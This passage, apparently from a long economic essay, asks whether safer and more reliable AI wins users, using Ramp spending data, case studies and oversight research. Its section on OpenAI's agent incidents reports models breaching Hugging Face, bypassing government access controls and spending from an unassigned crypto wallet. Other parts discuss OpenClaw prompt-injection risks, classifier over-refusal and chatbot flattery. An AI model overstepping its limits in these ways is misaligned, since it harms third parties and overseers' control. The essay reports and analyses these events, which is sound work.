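Moonshot probably had little choice about the method. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers, where Moonshot can't enforce a filter. Users can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing, as they did with Llama 2, but teaching it something it never learned is harder.

The change doubled the share of hacking tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which made it less useful to people who test the security of their own systems. But its predecessor had failed 67%, so security testers who upgraded still got a much better tool. As with Fable 5, whether the safeguard took anything away depends on what customers would have had without it.

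Even with the material removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on December 3 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* This is good evidence that a developer can weaken one dangerous skill without ruining the rest of the model. It is weaker evidence about adoption, because the index measures ability, not how many people use a model. Moonshot also never released the stronger version, so nobody can compare the two versions' popularity.

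### Age limits on companion chatbots

Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, removed its main feature for users under 18. In October 2025, it announced that they would lose open-ended chats by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day at first, and less as the date approached, according to Fortune (2025). They could still make videos and stories. The company also introduced age checks.

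About 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The website had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began, as Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. If teenagers visited as often as adults and all of them left, the site would lose about 18 million visits a month. The loss would be larger if teenagers visited more often than adults or if some had lied about their age, and smaller if some stayed for the videos or got past the age check.

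No published figures seem to show how use changed after the ban. Even a clear fall in visits to Character.AI wouldn't show that teenagers used AI less, because they could have moved to ChatGPT or another companion app. Measuring their total use would require a survey that followed the same teenagers across products.

Age limits could also increase use among adults. In late 2025, OpenAI planned to check users' ages, give teenagers a more restrictive model and allow adults to have erotic conversations. A company that can't tell adults from teenagers has to apply the same restrictions to everyone, so a reliable age check could let it loosen the rules for most of its users.

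### Whether users have to lose anything

The strongest reply to these cases is that better engineering can reduce harm and refusals together, and there are measurements to support it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer, two-stage version of Anthropic's filters. A small detector that uses little compute examines all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more careful AI model, which decides what to block. Anthropic ran the system for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it affect the answers, and it would have refused 0.05% of them. In Anthropic's tests, it was also harder to defeat than the other filters tested, including the previous generation.

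The new system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of filters. If those previous filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new ones add about 0.8%. The refusal rates are harder to compare because the 2025 figure counts conversations and the newer one counts individual requests. At one refusal per 2,000 requests, someone who asks 50 questions a month would be refused about once every three years.

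Because the trial didn't affect any answers, it couldn't show whether fewer refusals keep customers. Gains from better engineering can also shrink as models become more capable. Fable 5 came out months after the trial with safeguards broad enough to affect far more traffic, although Anthropic later narrowed them. Developers may therefore have to solve over-refusal again for each new generation of models.

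Engineering also seems to help with flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann randomly gave participants either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 without telling them which. People who had used GPT-5.2 were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again, nearly four times the effect of extra sycophancy. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024, so developers seem to have improved their products in other ways. But the participants had no history with GPT-4o, so their choices are weak evidence of how people who had come to see it as a friend would react.

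Another reply is that a failure can raise use in the short term without raising long-term adoption. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the April update. The only evidence over a longer period is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,364 people either discuss personal problems with one of three AIs in 12 sessions over three weeks or use no AI. People with the flattering AI felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over time. But they were no less likely to drop out than people with the other AIs. Participants earned a bonus for finishing, so the dropout rate is a poor test of whether they would have kept using the AI by choice.

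Flattery may reduce adoption more by leading to lawsuits than by boring users. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. A company could lose more users through settlements, new laws or age limits than by making its chatbot colder, but nobody has measured this. A company that looks only at its A/B tests would miss these losses, because they come months later and affect both versions of the product.

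Businesses may also value what consumers dislike. An employee may enjoy hearing that a sales forecast is excellent, but the employer loses money if it is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, on questions with a correct answer, chatting with the ordinary AI made participants more accurate, and the more sycophantic AI gave the right answer less often. An employer would therefore have a reason to pay for less flattery even if its staff slightly preferred more. This support is indirect because the participants were individuals making small decisions, and no experiment appears to have offered companies a choice between a flattering and a blunter AI.

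Businesses don't want every safeguard either, as the Pentagon showed when it asked Anthropic to remove two of them. A company that pays for a coding agent probably likes it to admit its mistakes but resents it refusing to test the company's own website for security holes. So whether businesses value a fix more than consumers do depends on whether the fix makes the work more accurate or prevents some of it.

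## Whether safer suppliers win more customers

Premise 4 was that a fix creates new use instead of moving customers between suppliers, and Ramp has the best public data for testing this. Businesses on Ramp have moved quickly towards Anthropic, which has presented itself as the safety-minded AI company since its founding. But coding ability explains the move better than safety does, and suppliers with far worse reputations have also grown. Most of the businesses Anthropic won would probably have paid for AI anyway.

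### What Ramp counts

Ramp counts a business as an AI company's customer in any month when it pays that company by card, invoice or bank transfer. A firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm with thousands. A firm that pays two suppliers counts towards both, so the suppliers' figures add up to more than overall adoption. Ramp's token figures come from a smaller group of businesses that use its tool for tracking token bills, and Ramp warns that this group doesn't represent all AI spending on its platform.

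Ramp's data covers some suppliers better than others. Google includes its Gemini models in Workspace, its office software, so Ramp probably undercounts Google's customers, as Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) acknowledges. Large companies often buy models under negotiated contracts or through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, according to *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026). When Anthropic first passed OpenAI on Ramp, an OpenAI spokesperson similarly objected that its large deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card", as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports. The objection is only partly right, because Ramp also counts invoices, but the largest companies are less likely to use Ramp at all.

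Surveys of bigger organisations produce a different ranking. In VentureBeat's August survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 33% of the 162 that named a main platform for agents chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. But Marshall notes that the leader has changed between surveys as the respondents have changed. Microsoft led in spring, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July. Ramp's figures are much steadier, so they are better for following changes over time, at least among US businesses like those that use Ramp.

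### How much of the rise is real

Ramp changed its method in June 2026 to capture more of what businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figures before and after the change aren't comparable. But Ramp's June update, the first post under the new method, gave both the level in May and the change since April. Subtracting the change from the May level gives the April figure under the new method.

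| Month | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Old | 7.9% | About 32% |
| January 2026 | Old | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | Old | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April 2026 | New (implied) | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| June 2026 | New | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August 2026 | New | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| October 2026 | New | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The new method added about 4 points to Anthropic's April figure and 7 to OpenAI's. From April to October, OpenAI gained about one point and Anthropic gained 6.3. Comparing the published figures for those months overstates the gains, at 8.3 points for OpenAI and 10.4 for Anthropic. Under the new method, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May, not in April as Ramp had announced. OpenAI was still a point ahead in April.

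The revision doesn't undermine the main finding that Anthropic grew from under 8% of businesses to almost 45% in 18 months. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) says Anthropic gained 21.8 points between January and July, which implies about 21.7% in January under the new method, only two points above the original figure. The correction for April 2025 was probably even smaller, since Anthropic had few customers then.

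Ramp also revises its figures slightly as late payments arrive. Its first figures for August were 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI, and a month later it had lowered both by about 0.3 points, so monthly changes of that size don't mean much.

### Safety, coding and price

Ramp first suggested that Anthropic was rising because Claude had become "cool", rather than because it was safer or better. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, published in March, Kharazian argued that choosing Claude was partly a signal of identity. One piece of evidence was that the singer Katy Perry had announced a switch to Claude after OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department. Kharazian also pointed out that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, which was cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks, and that Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that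 every plan had usage limits.

This is the closest Ramp comes to saying that safety wins customers, because Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms set the two companies apart. The timing offers slight support. Anthropic gained 2.8 points in January, 4.9 in February, 6.3 in March and 3.8 in April, so its largest gain came just after the dispute became public. But its growth had already been speeding up for months. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) concludes more modestly that businesses "shrugged it off" when the government called Anthropic a security risk, which doesn't show that they chose Anthropic for its safeguards.

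The pattern across industries fits coding better than safety as the main reason customers choose Anthropic. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI in information, which includes software companies (63% to 54%), in finance (52% to 46%) and in professional services (47% to 44%). OpenAI led in every other industry, including healthcare. Hospitals have at least as much reason as software companies to want a careful supplier, so if safety were the main attraction, Anthropic should have led in healthcare too. Finance fits either explanation, since banks are heavily regulated but also employ many programmers.

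Spending shows the same pattern. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. According to VentureBeat (2026), the share of Uber engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32% to 84% within months, and the company spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, largely on Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor.

Customers also seem to follow whichever coding model is best at the time. Palazzolo reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback* that many developers moved from Claude Code to Codex over the summer. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many suppliers' models, spending on OpenAI's models passed spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, for the first time since February 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier. Then Anthropic's share of token spending on Ramp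 rose from 51.3% in late September to 60.5% in late October. A reputation for safety changes too slowly to explain swings like these.

Some of what buyers call coding ability is reliability, though. An agent that breaks fewer programs is both more able and less prone to failure, so fixes could explain part of Claude Code's success. Ramp's data can't separate ability from reliability, but it does show a supplier growing while its service got worse. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that in April, Claude's users faced frequent outages and rate limits and were increasingly unhappy with its results. Anthropic still added 3.8 points that month, but this was well below the 6.3 points it had added in March, and it may have lost some customers because of the problems.

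Price has a clearer effect on how much AI businesses buy and which model they pick than on which company they buy from. Claude Fable 5 was the strongest model on sale in July and cost twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Fable 5's safeguards can hardly explain this, since they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Most of the money went to cheaper Anthropic models, and Opus 4.8 received 28.0% of Anthropic spending in July, according to Ramp figures that Willison (2026) reproduces. Some businesses now make a cheaper model the default for all staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

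Yet the cheaper company didn't win. Between late September and late October, the average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell from $0.80 to $0.46 for OpenAI and from $0.73 to $0.61 for Anthropic. OpenAI's share of tokens fell anyway, from 40.2% to 37.2%. (These averages depend on which models people use as well as on list prices.)

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service to estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models is just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut raises the number of tokens people buy by slightly more than 10% and leaves spending about the same. On Ramp this autumn, tokens rose 37.1% while the average price fell by about a fifth, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. That is probably too high, because token use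 was growing for other reasons too.

There seems to be no similar estimate of how many more tokens a business buys when the error rate halves. So a supplier deciding between a price cut and a fix can roughly predict the effect of the price cut, but has to guess at the effect of the fix.

### Grok

Suppliers can keep their customers after public scandals, which suggests that safety is not buyers' main concern. The clearest example is Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI). In July 2025, after an update, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. From late December 2025, users got it to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it in January 2026, and X then restricted the feature.

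Grok's share of the market for chatbot apps nevertheless rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 15.2% a year later, its highest yet, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the growth may even have come from people who wanted loosely restricted images. But by June, only 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users had a subscription, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

Businesses came later. Fewer than 2% of businesses on Ramp paid xAI in February, the month after the image scandal. The share reached 4.1% in September and 6.3% in October. Businesses didn't stay away for long, though nobody can say whether they would have come sooner without the scandals.

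The company had much more to sell by then. SpaceX had bought Cursor in a $60 billion deal and launched Grok Bot, an agent with its own virtual computer that signs in to a company's tools and carries out jobs staff describe in a chat window. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* puts the starting price at $120 a month. Kharazian credits the October gain to the coding tools and Grok Bot. The merger could also have inflated the gain if Ramp began counting some payments for Cursor's products as payments to SpaceXAI.

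Businesses also buy a different product from the one that caused the scandals. SpaceXAI advertises independent security audits, a promise not to train on customers' data, single sign-on and encryption keys that the customer controls. Security reviews check these things, which are unrelated to sexualised images on X, so a purchasing department could approve Grok without ignoring its own rules.

In *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*, analysts at the research firm Forrester are more doubtful. They point out that all 11 of xAI's co-founders have left, and tell technology managers to watch SpaceX "as a signal, not a supplier". The new customers seem to be spending little so far, because xAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell from 2.5% to 2.2% between late September and late October. But those figures leave out subscriptions such as Grok Bot.

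### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Within days, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it refused none of them. Italy blocked the app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices.

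Most of these findings appeared after people rushed to DeepSeek, so the rush is not evidence that users ignored them. The early users knew, at most, that the app was Chinese. They also had good reasons to try it. The app was free, and R1 performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's best generally available reasoning model. Anyone could download the model's weights, and developers who used it through DeepSeek's own service paid $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1.

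Only 0.3% of American businesses on Ramp paid DeepSeek in September 2026. This looks like the best example so far of security concerns keeping buyers away, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* lists trust among OpenAI's and Anthropic's advantages over Chinese rivals. But the figure leaves out firms that run DeepSeek's models on their own servers or through an American company that hosts them. About 3.6% of businesses on Ramp paid such a hosting company in August, though these companies offer hundreds of models, so only some of their customers use DeepSeek.

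Hosting R1 elsewhere also fixes the worst security problem without DeepSeek's help, because the customer's data never reaches DeepSeek. A business that does this rejects DeepSeek as a supplier but still uses its model. R1 could still give it harmful answers, but few businesses care about that as much as they care about their data.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. By early February 2026, more than 140,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the site where developers share code. A star is a bookmark, so the count is a better measure of interest than of use.

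Unlike DeepSeek's early users, the people installing OpenClaw had plenty of warning. The agent could read email, run commands and visit websites, so a prompt injection could do serious damage. The security company Koi found 341 malicious add-ons among the 2,857 in OpenClaw's online store. One of the project's maintainers warned that the agent was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

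OpenClaw offered an assistant that carried out tasks, when the big companies' agents often asked for permission and could reach fewer apps. The missing safeguards were part of the attraction. Its early users were also mostly enthusiasts risking their own computers, and some companies banned it from work machines. A personal user with little to lose has a small *L* in the simple model above, so using it without checking its work can make sense at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable to a bank.

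OpenClaw is hard to count in supplier shares because it is free software that needs a separate model. Many of its users paid Anthropic or OpenAI for one, so a product with weak safeguards brought revenue to suppliers with stronger ones, until Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use in outside tools. Other companies also learned from OpenClaw what people wanted. Constellation Research describes Grok Bot as resembling a user-friendly OpenClaw, and OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Despite its flaws, OpenClaw probably did create new use, which better-protected products could then take over.

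### OpenAI's agent incidents

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 allow a rough test of whether a supplier's failures drive customers away. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had caused a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were taking part in a security test, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack.

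TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26 OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents. By mid-October, its list of incidents had reached 19. In one, a model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

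Three sources give figures from before and after the first disclosure. Two are from companies that handle business payments, Ramp and Slash (*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, 2026). The third, Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), repeats revenue figures that the Wall Street Journal got from insiders.

| Measure | Before | After |
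|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Ramp that pay OpenAI | 39.5% (June) | 40.6% (October) |
| Businesses on Ramp that pay Anthropic | 42.4% (June) | 44.8% (October) |
| OpenAI's share of AI spending on Slash | 49.9% (June) | 30.0% (July) |
| OpenAI's revenue growth | Not given | 50% from the second quarter to the third, then flat to the end of November |

Slash customers spent about a quarter more on OpenAI in July than in June, so its smaller share of AI spending does not show a customer revolt. Total AI spending on Slash roughly doubled over the same period, and spending on Anthropic roughly tripled. Fable 5 had come back on sale on July 1, after the government lifted its export restrictions, and Opus 5 came out on July 24. OpenAI's disclosure came 21 days into July, too late to explain much of the change.

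OpenAI did better in Ramp's figures after the disclosure. Between April and June, it lost 0.1 points under the new method while Anthropic gained 3.9. Between June and October, it gained 1.1 while Anthropic gained 2.4. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, cut its prices and had a coding agent that developers were switching to. Any of these could have outweighed the harm from the incidents, so the improvement doesn't show that attacking Hugging Face helped.

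OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in October and November, after most of the incidents had become public. Its annualised revenue was then about $50 billion, 20% below what one source said the company had hoped for. According to Landymore, insiders blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2 and customers who weren't increasing their spending. They may be right, though staff may also prefer to blame one weak product rather than a loss of trust.

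The comparison is also weak because no single date separates before from after. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, OpenAI often found them months later, and it published them in batches between July and October. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the September batch. Customers who reacted to the whole series would have done so gradually, and gradual changes are hard to tell from an existing trend.

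Anthropic isn't a clean comparison either. Its own models had taken unauthorised actions in tests, so a customer who left OpenAI over the incidents had no obviously safe alternative. The incidents also happened mainly while OpenAI was training or testing models. Customers' own agents hadn't misbehaved, so customers could reasonably wonder whether the news concerned them.

Finally, Ramp's data would miss a small effect. Ramp later corrected its August figures by 0.3 points, or about 250 of its 85,000 businesses, so OpenAI could have lost nearly 1% of its customers on Ramp without anyone noticing. A firm that moved most of its work to Claude but kept a few ChatGPT subscriptions would also still count as an OpenAI customer. The data does rule out a mass departure. If one in ten of OpenAI's business customers had left over the incidents, its share would have dropped by about four points unless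 a similar number of new customers had arrived.

The incidents could also lose OpenAI customers indirectly. The company froze or slowed some of its research after the break-in, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. If those delays made its next models weaker, it would lose customers because of the incidents, but the loss would look like the result of a disappointing launch.

### New users or second suppliers

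In February, Kharazian asked whether Anthropic was taking OpenAI's customers, selling to them as a second supplier, or winning businesses that were new to AI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* favours the second-supplier explanation, because about 79% of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI. It rules out Anthropic taking OpenAI's customers, because customers cancelled at about the same rate at both companies, around 4% a month.

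That second argument is weaker than it looks. If 4% of customers cancel each month, nearly 40% cancel within a year, though some come back. OpenAI's total stayed level because new customers replaced the ones who left, and equal cancellation rates don't show where those customers went. Ramp later reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another supplier. *The Great AI Switching*, an unofficial dashboard built on Ramp data, defines a similar kind of figure as the share who used another supplier first. If Ramp's 43% means the same, many of those firms could have kept their old supplier, and the two findings don't conflict.

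The overlap has shrunk since then. Of the businesses that paid either company in spring, 52% paid both, and these made up about two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. A growing number of businesses therefore pay Anthropic and not OpenAI. Many of these are new to AI, since by February Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between the two. A year earlier, OpenAI was winning most of them.

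So some of Anthropic's customers are new users of AI. Premise 4 is about whether they would have started anyway, and the overall adoption rate suggests that most would have. Under the new method, Anthropic gained about 17 points between January and April 2026, or 5.6 a month, but only about one a month between April and October. Growth in overall adoption slowed much less, from about 1.3 points a month in the first period (46.8% to 50.6%) to about 1.0 in the second (50.6% to 56.8%).

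Overall adoption grew no more slowly when OpenAI was winning the new customers. It rose from 35% in March 2025 to 43.8% in September 2025, about 1.5 points a month. Businesses seem to start paying for AI at a fairly steady rate, whichever supplier is most popular.

The June revision could distort this comparison if it also raised overall adoption. That seems unlikely, because Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* originally put overall adoption at 43.8% for September 2025, and the current series implies the same figure. The revision probably assigned more suppliers to businesses that Ramp already counted as AI users.

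SpaceXAI's jump in October looks similar. Its share rose by 2.2 points while overall adoption rose by about one point. Unless many firms gave up AI that month, more than half of SpaceXAI's net gain came from businesses already paying for AI. At least 28.6% of all businesses on Ramp paid both Anthropic and OpenAI in October, and some presumably now pay three suppliers.

Developers behave similarly. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that new models differ a lot in whether they attract new use or take it from rivals. Premise 4 may therefore hold for some releases but not others. The releases that add use are plausibly those that make a new kind of task possible, which few fixes to existing products do.

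A second supplier could still lead a firm to use AI for more work, by giving it a model suited to each task. In June, the median business that paid for a platform offering many models spent $248 per employee on AI, against $10.59 for the median firm paying for any AI, according to Ramp. Of these platform customers, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. But heavy users have the most reason to try several suppliers, so the heavy use probably came first in many cases. In October, when SpaceXAI's customer numbers grew by half, total AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65%.

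## Whether faster adoption leaves fewer failures in total

If fixing failures speeds up adoption, AI could cause more failures overall even though each use is safer, because people use it more. The total number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. For example, 100 uses at a failure rate of 10% produce 10 failures. If a fix lowers the rate to 2% and use grows to 1,000, there are 20 failures. The total falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls, which in this example means less than fivefold.

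But the rise from 10 failures to 20 doesn't show that the fix made things worse, because use might have grown anyway. If use would have reached 1,000 without the fix, there would have been 100 failures, so the fix prevented 80. If the fix caused all the growth, it added 10. The total would be the same with or without the fix if use would have doubled to 200 without it, which isn't much growth for AI. At the pace seen on Ramp this autumn, the number of tokens that businesses buy doubles in a little over two months.

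Most fixes probably don't raise the total number of failures, because use doesn't grow enough to offset the lower failure rate. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who saw an AI tool fail 10% of the time bid about 29% more to use it than people who saw it fail 50% of the time. If use rose in proportion to the bids, the lower failure rate would reduce total failures by about 74%. A fix can raise the total if it lets a developer release a product it was holding back. Hardly anyone was using that product before, so nearly all its failures are additional, unless its users would otherwise have relied on something worse.

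Volume can also grow for reasons unrelated to the fix. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to produce. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

The number of failures also doesn't measure how bad they are. If people trust a more reliable agent with more serious work, the average failure does more damage. If failures rise from 10 at $20 each to 20 at $500 each, the count doubles but the total harm rises from $200 to $10,000.

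### Less checking

Many failures do little harm if someone catches them, but people check less as a system improves. The table extends the example with invented figures for how many failures users catch.

| | Before the fix | After the fix, same checking | After the fix, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of failures that users catch | 80% | 80% | 50% |
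| Failures that nobody catches | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Less checking can make the finished work worse even when use doesn't grow. In the simple model above, a worker who loses $500 for each missed error checks everything until the AI is 99.2% reliable and then stops. In 1,000 tasks, no errors get through at 99% reliability, seven at 99.3% and one at 99.9%. The worker is right to stop checking, because the time saved is worth more than the errors cost, but customers see more mistakes than they did at 99%.

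The best experimental evidence comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect AI, a good AI, a weaker AI or no AI, and told them what kind of help they were getting. Recruiters with better AI were less accurate than those with weaker AI, spent less time on each application and were more likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, since they were the ones who could improve on a weak AI's advice. The study tested a single task, and its AI recommended candidates instead of writing text, so the effect may be a different size with chatbots.

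People's beliefs about a system's error rate may matter as much as the true rate. Lijo told AI reviewers that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. They made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, out of a possible nine, than when they knew the true rate. If people behave similarly, a supplier that exaggerates a fix could increase the number of uncaught errors without changing its product.

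People also find it hard to reject a wrong answer once they have seen it. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving human skills alongside AI, cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced mammogram readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw the AI's low-confidence answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time.

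Better design can avoid some of this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of a fact-checking assistant. When the assistant showed only the evidence it had found, without a verdict, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly. On claims it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% they scored without help. Versions that gave more direct help improved accuracy the most when the AI was right, but also reduced it the most when the AI was wrong.

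Workers often judge AI output by shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on human oversight, reports that experienced programmers trust an agent's plan to show what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study in which service workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

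Managers could pay workers to check carefully, but this gets more expensive as errors become rarer. If the firm pays a bonus for each error found, the bonus has to grow tenfold whenever errors become ten times rarer, because workers then do ten times as many checks to find one. Bastani and Cachon reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 model, according to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). *Flow-by-Flow* adds that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so even a motivated checker may do worse.

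Workers may also lose the ability to check the AI's work. In *The Institutional Window*'s model, they have to do a share *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*) of cases without AI to keep their skills. Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how quickly people learn from dealing with a failure and *γ* is how quickly their skill fades. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, they have to do half of all cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Few employers would accept 91%, since it removes most of the reason for buying the AI.

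### Invented citations

Court cases give the longest public record of one kind of AI failure. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, tracks decisions in cases where someone filed material that AI had invented, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. He had found 129 by spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, the total had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, which is about 18 times as many.

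New cases have been falling this year, however. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found 117 in the fourth when Robert's article appeared, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though that figure will probably rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

Lawyers' use of AI has grown over the same period, so the failure rate has probably fallen faster than use has risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But Hicks notes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves, and there is no similar figure for them.

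Better models aren't the only possible reason for the fall. Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and some now require filers to confirm that the authorities they cite exist. But punishment doesn't always work. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who was told about an invented precedent and promised that it wouldn't happen again. In April, the state's supreme court sanctioned him for briefs full of false citations.

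AI may also be making mistakes that are harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A clerk can discover that a case is invented with one search, but has to read a real case to discover that a quotation from it is false. If errors like these have replaced some of the invented cases, Charlotin's count would fall by more than the number of errors.

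The count also depends on what courts write down and what researchers can find. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers court decisions and doesn't try to count every fake citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how a legal database changed its wording for invented cases, which broke an alert that librarians had used to find them. A researcher who relied on that alert would have seen cases drop only because the wording changed.

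Invented citations in scientific papers were still increasing in August 2025, when the best data ends. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references matched no known work even before chatbots, because of typing errors and gaps in databases, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its earlier level. The excess was between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the archive. They estimate that the four archives they studied took in about 147,000 invented citations in 2025.

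The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically, may explain the delay. Models were improving throughout this period, so use seems to have grown faster than the failure rate fell, although the study didn't measure how often the models invented citations. Court cases were also still rising in August 2025, and the number in science may have peaked since.

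Later checks caught few of these errors. Moderators at one large preprint archive let through an estimated 78.8% of invented citations, and 85.3% of the invented citations in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published journal versions. Science has better indexes and more reviewers than most fields, so invented facts in ordinary business documents probably go uncorrected even more often.

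### Incident counts and the 65% survey

Incident databases are harder to interpret because their editors depend on what other people report. The AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on news stories, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024. Incidents per ChatGPT user therefore fell by about half, but this doesn't show that the failure rate halved, because many of the incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT and journalists don't report a constant share of failures.

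Editors can also count failures that AI didn't cause. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes a tracker that listed a Nebraska court case among its 48 incidents, although the lawyer denied using AI to write the passage and the court never established where its false citations came from. One doubtful case in 48 hardly changes the total, but it shows how an editor who expects AI failures may blame AI when the cause is unclear.

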